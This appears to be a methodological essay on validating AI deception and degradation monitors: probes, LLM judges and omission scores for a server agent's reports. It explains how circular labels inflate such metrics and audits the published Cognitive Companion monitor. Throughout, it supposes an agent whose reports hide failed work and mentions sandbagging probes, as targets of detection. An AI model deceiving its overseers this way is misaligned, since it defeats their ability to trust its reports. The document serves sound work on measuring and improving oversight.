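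Suppose the engineer has independent labels and is comparing omission with a rival idea, that long reports are deceptive. She considers four omission thresholds equally plausible at first. The labels are 1, 8, 2 and 1 times as probable under these four as under the rival. The average is 3, so the odds of omission against length triple. The probability of the second threshold, if omission is right, also rises from 1/4 to 8/12. She can validly use the same labels in this way to both tune the metric and support it. It would be a mistake to tune first and then report only the best threshold's ratio of 8, as if she had never considered the others.

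Steele and Werndl find this kind of reasoning in a 2002 study by Harvey and Kaufmann, who fitted two groups of climate models to past temperatures, one with both natural and human influences and one with only human influences. All the versions that fitted about as well as the best one included natural influences, and these versions also halved the plausible range for the effect of aerosols. Worrall would say that part of the data determined the aerosol value and the rest supported the model. Steele and Werndl object that splitting the data this way can waste information about the aerosol value.

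They do accept a limit on reusing evidence. A detective who suspects a rich visitor because of an expensive earring at the crime scene can't become more suspicious by considering the earring again. If three past incidents led the engineer to think of omission, her initial confidence already reflects them, and she shouldn't count them again as test cases.

Mayo judges a test by its *severity*. A hypothesis passes a severe test if it fits the data and would very probably have fitted worse had it been false. Mayo (2008), in *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*, calls a test "use-constructed" if someone builds or selects a hypothesis to fit some data and then uses the same data as evidence for it. Such a test can still be severe. If the engineer counts 412 commands in a log, the log is both the source of the number and the evidence for it, but a careful count would very probably have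 given a different result if the true number were different.

Severity also explains the dispute over brain scans. A properly corrected search of the whole brain severely tests whether a correlation exists, but not how large it is. In the engineer's case, reaching an AUROC of 0.60 against independent labels is a severe test, because a useless metric would rarely score that high.

In *Use-Novelty, Severity, and a Systematic Neglect of Relevant Alternatives*, Iseda (1999) accepts that evidence used to build a hypothesis can sometimes test it severely, but argues that whether a test is good also depends on whether the procedure systematically ignores relevant alternatives. The engineer's procedure would ignore them if she only compared omission with report length and never considered reports that mention every command but lie about one.

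No single theory settles when fresh data are necessary. Steele and Werndl (2016), in *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science*, find that classical hypothesis tests can use the same data for tuning and confirmation (double counting), while cross-validation partly supports the demand for separate data. Cross-validation tunes a model on all but one portion of the data, tests it on that portion, and repeats this for the others. In *Model-Selection Theory*, they conclude that the usual rule against double counting is too crude. Psychologists disagree in a similar way about preregistration, which means recording an analysis plan in advance, and Rubin (2025) notes that some critics question the usual warnings about "double use" of data.

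None of these arguments justifies testing a metric against labels computed from it. The engineer's labels come from her own metric, so they always match it. On Worrall's view, that match doesn't support the general idea behind the metric. Its Bayesian likelihood ratio is 1, and the test has no severity. Climate models are different because the temperatures come from the atmosphere, and a model may fit them badly however much anyone tunes it.

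### Circular checks as tests of implementation

A check whose result is known in advance can still reveal mistakes in carrying out the design. For example, when Jayabahu's ally-trained probe is tested on rival conversations, its AUROC for the expected answer must equal 1 minus its AUROC for the true value, because the two labels are opposites. Jayabahu checked this in 751 combinations of experimental setup and layer, and the largest deviation was 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, about the size of a rounding error in computer arithmetic. As Jayabahu says, the result tests only whether the code does what it should. A deviation of 0.05 would have revealed a fault, such as labels attached to the wrong conversations.

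The engineer can run the same kind of check before she pays for independent labels. If she labels jobs by whether the omission score exceeds 0.4, the AUROC should be 1.00. If it is 0.97, something is wrong. Perhaps her program counts a command twice when the agent retries it, or matches some reports with the wrong log. She can't trust the program's other results until she finds the fault.

Suppose she is 80% sure that the program is correct, and a faulty program would pass the check 30% of the time. A pass raises her confidence to 0.80/(0.80 + 0.20 × 0.30), or 93%. A failure lowers it to zero. Neither result changes the odds that omission is a sign of deception.

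A failed check indicates a bug only if the person running it knows what a correct program would produce. The correlation of 0.80 between a score and its own median-split label doesn't indicate a bug, and neither does the 95% of deviance that Hagmann and colleagues could explain in the kidney score.

The check also can't find errors that the score and the label share. If the same code reads the logs for both and skips every tenth command, the AUROC will still be 1.00. The engineer can catch more errors by writing the labeling code separately, or by working out twenty labels by hand.

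A circular check would have caught the threshold error in the original Apollo probe. Its developers wanted to flag 1% of honest responses. They could have applied the finished threshold to the honest responses they had used to set it and counted how many it flagged. This would have shown that the false-alarm rate was not the intended 1%, although it would not have tested whether the probe could detect lies.

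Tests on easy cases can be useful for a similar reason. A researcher might first try a sandbagging probe on models that she has told in the prompt to sandbag. If the probe fails even then, she has a reason to examine it before building a model organism. But this failure is harder to interpret than a failed implementation check, because even a correctly built probe may fail. For example, the Apollo probe failed on prompted lies about a user's gender, and the cause wasn't clear from the failure alone.

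Sometimes the aim is just to reproduce the label. A hospital program that calculates liver scores from bilirubin should match the official table, so any mismatch is an error. A company might also train a probe that uses little compute to imitate a slow LLM monitor. Agreement with the monitor is then the right measure of how well the probe imitates it, even though the monitor supplied the labels. But if the monitor misses half of all deceptive reports, a probe that imitates it perfectly will miss the same ones.

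## Methods for separating design from independent evidence

The engineer with the server agent needs evidence that doesn't come from the metric's design to claim that her metric detects deception. She can look for that evidence in five steps, starting with the easiest.

### Tracing what the metric and label share

The engineer lists every rule, input, prompt, model and person that went into the metric, does the same for the label, and marks whatever appears on both lists. For her omission score, the two-fifths rule appears on both, which is enough to show that the validation is circular.

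The lists have to cover how the files were made as well as the finished files. The label's list should include any language model that drafted the annotators' instructions and any colleague who had seen the scores before settling disputed labels.

This step can expose fully circular validation, but it can't show how much a partial overlap matters. Some overlap is unavoidable, because anyone who judges a report has to read it. The lists also omit overlaps that nobody knows about, such as web pages that two companies both used to train their models.

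### Scoring the shared material by itself

Next, the evaluator gives a baseline only the material that the metric and the labels share, and scores it against the same labels. If she suspects that the overlap is in the wording, the baseline can be a text classifier. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared its probes with a classifier that received short sequences of characters from the input text and none of the model's activations. Hagmann and Riezler's additive models serve a similar purpose when the shared material is a set of measurements.

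Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.85. If report length alone reaches 0.84, the test gives almost no reason to think the probe uses anything else. If length reaches only 0.50, it is unlikely to explain the probe's score, but some other shared feature still could. A baseline of 0.75 is harder to interpret. The extra 0.10 might come from the construct, or the probe might capture the shared material better than the baseline does.

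As with the surface predictors for LLM judges, a high baseline means that the labels provide little evidence that the metric works, though the labels may still be correct.

### Control tasks

A probe can also score well because it is flexible enough to memorize its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 possible tags, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model.

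For the *control task*, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept it wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might count as a preposition in every sentence. They drew the random tags in roughly the same proportions as the real ones. Grammar doesn't predict these tags, so a probe can learn them only by recognizing each word and remembering its tag. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones:

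| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one large hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Same network with a much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real tags. But the large network can memorize nearly any tag for a word, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar.

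Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, so probes there rely more on word identity.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike the real one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it the same tag every time, so the best solution is to memorize each word's tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure penalizes a probe that needs many examples or parameters to become accurate.

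In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method got 74.48% of the random tags right, which made it look like the least selective probe, while other tests suggested it was the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that activations contain nothing that helps with random tags, since they do contain the identity of the word.

Some recent work uses a looser version. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a control task as assigning random labels to inputs, without requiring that the same word always get the same label. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), researchers shuffled the labels of a three-way task, and average accuracy fell from between 0.69 and 0.91 with the real labels to 0.332, which is chance. Circular labels would also pass this check, as in the example of the researcher who shuffled her "fearful" labels.

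A stricter control revealed six false positives in *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026). On a task about the colors of objects, a decoder was counted as correct if the right answer was among its top ten guesses. For one Llama model, it was correct 82.4% of the time, but a control decoder was correct 88.2%. There were only about eight colors, so ten guesses could cover them all.

Researchers can check for circular labels by assigning random labels according to the condition that produced each example. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether an internal state, copied from a model's reasoning into another run, will lead to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control gives every position its own random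 label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other, so they were detecting more than position.

The engineer could do the same with system prompts. If she used forty prompts to produce her jobs, she can give each prompt a random label and train a second probe on those labels. If the second probe does as well as the first on new jobs with the same prompts, the first may only have recognized the prompts. She can then shuffle the real labels within each prompt. If the prompt determined the label, shuffling changes nothing because all the labels within a prompt are identical, so the selectivity is exactly zero for any probe. If she labeled the separate steps of each job, she should exchange the labels of whole jobs, because steps of the same job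 are not independent. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this with whole sequences.

### Labels from people who cannot see the design

The third step is to get new labels from people who know neither the metric's score nor the condition that produced each example. The engineer could mix jobs from all her prompts, remove the prompts, and have colleagues compare each report with the state of the server. She should give them a definition of a false report, but no rule about omissions.

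A researcher who can afford only automatic graders can at least choose ones unrelated to the system they grade. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), no judge rated a model from its own provider, so Gemini did not grade responses from Gemini or Gemma. This prevents judges from favoring their own company's models, but it does not remove biases that all the judges share.

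The most informative jobs are those where the agent doesn't behave as prompted, either because it reports its failures accurately despite being told to hide them or because it reports falsely without being told to. On these jobs, labels based on the prompt differ from labels based on inspection, so the engineer can see which labels her probe's output matches.

Blinding keeps labelers from copying the score or the prompt directly, but they can still share a bias with the metric. If colleagues distrust short reports and the probe responds to length, their labels will agree with the probe because of length rather than honesty. Inspectors can also miss a lie that left no trace on the server.

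### Changing the construct and the cues separately

In the fourth step, the engineer makes matched examples. She first changes whether a report is true while keeping the cues the same. For example, a report mentions all ten of the agent's commands and says that a backup succeeded. In one version of the job the backup succeeded, and in the other it failed. A metric for deception should give the second version a higher score, but her omission score is zero for both.

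Then she does the reverse, removing the harmless folder listings from a truthful report. The report is still truthful, but its omission score rises past 0.4. A dozen pairs like these would have revealed both faults before she paid for any labels.

People have to check that each edit did what the researcher intended, and she should decide in advance how often they must agree. Chen and colleagues required agreement of 0.75 in their test of judges.

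Changing cues by hand gives the most direct evidence that a metric responds to the construct it is meant to measure, but only for the cues the researcher thought to change. Lies written by hand may also differ from the ones the agent tells in practice.

### Crossing constructs with methods

Investigators can't make matched examples for constructs they can't edit, such as a person's anxiety. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed a method that needs only correlations. Every score reflects both a construct and a method of measuring it, and two scores can agree because they share either one. To separate these explanations, an investigator measures at least two constructs by at least two methods and compares the correlations among all the scores.

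Suppose the engineer measures deception and carelessness, each in two ways. An LLM judge reads the report, and staff inspect the server. The numbers in this matrix are invented:

| | Deception, judge | Carelessness, judge | Deception, staff | Carelessness, staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, judge | (0.74) | | | |
| Carelessness, judge | 0.54 | (0.74) | | |
| Deception, staff | 0.40 | 0.08 | (0.73) | |
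| Carelessness, staff | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.22 | (0.73) |

They come from a simple model in which every component has variance 1, the two constructs correlate at 0.2, and the noise brings each score's variance to 1:

judge's score = 0.5 × construct + 0.7 × judge's habits + noise

staff's score = 0.8 × construct + 0.3 × staff's habits + noise

The judge's habits affect both of its scores. For example, it may mark short reports down for everything. The figures in parentheses are reliabilities.

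Campbell and Fiske give four criteria:

1. Measures of the same construct by different methods should correlate substantially. Here they correlate at 0.40.
2. That correlation should be higher than the one between measures that share neither construct nor method. It is, since that one is 0.08.
3. It should also be higher than the correlation between different constructs measured by the same method. The staff's scores pass (0.40 against 0.22), but the judge's fail (0.40 against 0.54).
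4. The constructs should relate to each other in the same pattern whichever method is used. Checking this requires at least three constructs.

The third criterion shows that sharing the judge matters more than sharing the construct. The engineer would have missed this if she had validated the judge's deception score against labels from a second run of the same judge. The correlation would have been 0.74, but it would have measured reliability rather than validity. Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between methods that are as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between methods that are as different as possible. They regard independence as a matter of degree.

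The matrix can still help when the methods aren't fully independent. Suppose the staff learned to inspect jobs by studying the judge's verdicts and picked up all its habits. This adds 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, to every correlation between methods, so 0.40 becomes 0.61 and 0.08 becomes 0.29, but the difference between them is still 0.32. Campbell and Fiske call this difference *relative validity*.

But the matrix can't detect a shared rule that affects only one construct. If the judge's prompt and the staff's instructions both define deception as leaving out two-fifths of the commands, only the two deception scores become more alike. The matrix then looks better than it should, so she has to rely on her lists from the first step to catch the shared rule.

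Campbell and Fiske found that strong method effects were common. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated each other on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and took a word-association test for the same traits. The ratings of different traits had correlations of 0.63 to 0.78 with each other. Ratings and test scores for the same trait had correlations of only 0.10 to 0.16.

AI benchmarks have a similar problem. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they tested whether a shared concept or a shared scoring format better predicted similar rankings. When they divided formats only into LLM judges and everything else, the coefficient was 0.526 for format and −0.058 for concept. Not every concept was tested in every format,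 so format may stand in for other differences between the benchmarks. Desai and colleagues also note that they did not adjust for models' general ability.

Agreement between methods, the first criterion, is much easier to achieve than the full set. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied the first three criteria to language models that play people with assigned personalities. Of 360 tests, 99% passed the first, but only 68% passed all three.

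Even a good multitrait-multimethod matrix is less informative when its methods are similar. *EviDial* (2026) reports average correlations of 0.738 for the same depression symptom under different protocols and 0.309 for different symptoms under the same protocol, but it warns that these figures "do not independently confirm construct validity."

The original criteria also rely on raw correlations, which mix real differences with measurement error. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) correct for this in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* by measuring each combination of trait and method with several questions, and then test each criterion formally. More elaborate statistical models often fail to produce a solution, even on simulated data built to suit them.

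### Predicting an outcome in advance

The fifth step is to predict something that the metric's design did not use. If the agent's reports hide failures, staff will sometimes redo work that the agent called successful. Suppose they redo 15% of such jobs within a month. Before the month begins, the engineer could predict that staff will redo at least 12 of the 40 highest-scoring jobs.

A useless metric would achieve this about 1.2% of the time, while a metric whose top jobs have a 35% chance of needing to be redone would achieve it about 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 66, so a success would be strong evidence that the metric predicts redone work.

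She has to hide the scores from staff until the month is over, or they may check high-scoring jobs more closely and find more to redo. If high-scoring jobs are redone more often, the reason may be that long, complicated jobs involve both more omissions and more mistakes, so she should compare jobs of similar length. If they aren't redone more often, the metric may be bad, or hidden failures may rarely lead to redone work.

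### Auditing the Cognitive Companion

Khan and Khan (2026), in *The Cognitive Companion*, describe a monitor that detects when an agent starts looping, drifts off its task or gets stuck. One version asks a language model to assess the agent's three most recent steps. The other uses a linear probe on the agent's activations. If either detects a problem, the system adds guidance to the agent's context. Khan and Khan call their work a feasibility study and disclose most of the limits discussed here.

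The same model, Gemma 4 E4B, was the agent, the source of the probe's labels and the judge of quality in the main experiments:

| Evidence | Where it came from | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| The probe's AUROC of 0.840 | 35 of Gemma's own assessments | The probe can partly predict what Gemma would say |
| Better quality scores | Gemma grading Gemma's work | Gemma prefers some of the resulting text |
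| Less repetition | The share of words that consecutive steps have in common | The wording repeats less on some tasks |
| No measured overhead | Running time | The probe is cheap to run |

The AUROC of 0.840 is uncertain even as a measure of agreement with Gemma. Khan and Khan had 25 steps labeled "on track" and 10 labeled "degraded", which gives a 95% interval of about 0.67 to 1.00 by a standard approximation. The figure is also the highest result from four layers, which averaged 0.765. A later round of data had only 3 degraded steps out of 32, too few to calculate a cross-validated AUROC. The main intervention experiment belongs to that later round, so the 0.840 seems to describe a different probe from the one that guided the agent.

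Khan and Khan report no baseline built from shared material. The 35 steps came from a handful of tasks, and Gemma may have called more steps "degraded" on some tasks than on others. If so, a probe could score well by recognizing the topic. Someone with the data could test this in minutes by predicting the labels from the task name and step number alone.

The gain in quality is also uncertain. Across six tasks, the probe version beat the unmonitored agent by an average of 0.471 standard deviations, but the gain on one task, the Liar Paradox, was 2.04. Without that task, the average is 0.16. Khan and Khan warn that having Gemma grade its own work may bias the scores. They also found that quality was sometimes similar or better when the monitor never intervened. Guidance can't explain an improvement in those runs because the agent received none. They list judge bias and random variation as possible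 causes, and either could also have produced part of the gain in the other runs.

The repetition measure is the most independent evidence of a benefit because it is a formula that uses no model. On the Liar Paradox, the language-model version reduced average repetition from 0.367 to 0.176 in one comparison. Averaged across the six tasks, however, the language-model version had almost no effect on repetition (+0.014 standard deviations), while the probe version reduced it by 0.646 standard deviations, with a standard error of roughly 0.45.

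Less repetition also doesn't necessarily mean better reasoning, since any interruption may introduce new words. Khan and Khan could test whether interruptions alone explain the benefit by adding guidance at random times, as often as the probe does. If random guidance worked equally well, the benefit would come from the interruptions rather than the probe's ability to detect a problem.

They conclude that the monitor helps on open-ended tasks and on tasks that tend to cause loops, but not on structured ones. Their results for individual tasks don't support this conclusion for the probe. Three of the six category averages they report don't follow from those results. Recalculated, the probe's averages are +0.61 for loop-prone tasks, +0.44 for open-ended tasks and +0.37 for structured tasks, the last of which they report as 0.00. With two tasks per category, the differences between these averages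 mean little.

Khan and Khan plan to use an outside judge or human annotators, at least 200 examples of each class, and new kinds of task. The new tasks matter because probes trained on labels often transfer badly. *Circe* (2026), which promotes a rival method that needs no labels, reports AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.58 for two such methods when judging whether a model's own answers were correct on four benchmarks. Researchers could also predict in advance that, on programming tasks with automatic tests, runs the probe flags early will fail more often than other runs if nobody intervenes.

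### What independent evidence costs

The lists, simple baselines and a few matched examples take hours or days. Human labels take more work, but a study doesn't always need many. If the true AUROC is 0.75, 50 examples of each class will estimate it to within about 0.10, and 200 of each to within about 0.05. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) used 256 human labels to correct LLM judges. On a benchmark where surface features misled the judges, agreement with people rose from 0.437 to 0.774 with a probe and to 0.881 with fine-tuning. Neither method helped on a benchmark where length was uninformative.

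A full comparison of constructs and methods can take a lot of computing time. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on H200 graphics processors. They released their data, so a developer with a new benchmark can run it on some of the same models and compare the results with theirs.

Random sampling requires more labeling when the event is rare. If 1 job in 100 is deceptive, the engineer would have to inspect about 5,000 random jobs to find 50 deceptive ones. If she inspected only the jobs her monitor flags, she would learn nothing about the deceptive jobs it misses.

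A compromise is to inspect every flagged job and a random sample of the rest, without telling the inspectors which are which. Suppose the monitor flags 200 of 10,000 jobs, and the inspectors find that 60 of those are deceptive. They also find 4 deceptive jobs in a random sample of 400 of the 9,800 unflagged jobs. Each sampled job represents 24.5 unflagged jobs, so the monitor missed an estimated 98 deceptive jobs and caught an estimated 38% of the total. Because the sample contained only 4 deceptive jobs, the true share caught could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 69%. Inspecting more unflagged jobs can narrow that range.

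### Reporting without an independent label

Some methods can't be used when independent labels don't exist or are too expensive to obtain. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) states that its technique for estimating a judge's uncertainty doesn't work without ground-truth verdicts.

A developer can still report agreement, as long as the claim names what the metric agreed with. For example, if the labels are Gemma's assessments, it is accurate to say that the probe predicts Gemma's assessments with an AUROC of 0.84, but not that it detects degraded reasoning with that AUROC. The report should also list the items that the metric and the labels share, and give the score of the best baseline built from those items.

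The developer can also state how much the conclusion depends on label quality. Suppose a monitor agrees with its labels on 90% of jobs, and the developer assumes that 80% of the labels are correct. The monitor is then correct on between 70% and 90% of jobs. It reaches 90% only if the label is wrong every time the two disagree. If disagreement is equally likely whether the label is right or wrong, the monitor is correct on 74%. If the monitor and labels share a design, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the figure will be closer to 70%. The developer can repeat the calculation for other assumptions about the labels so that readers can decide which one they believe.
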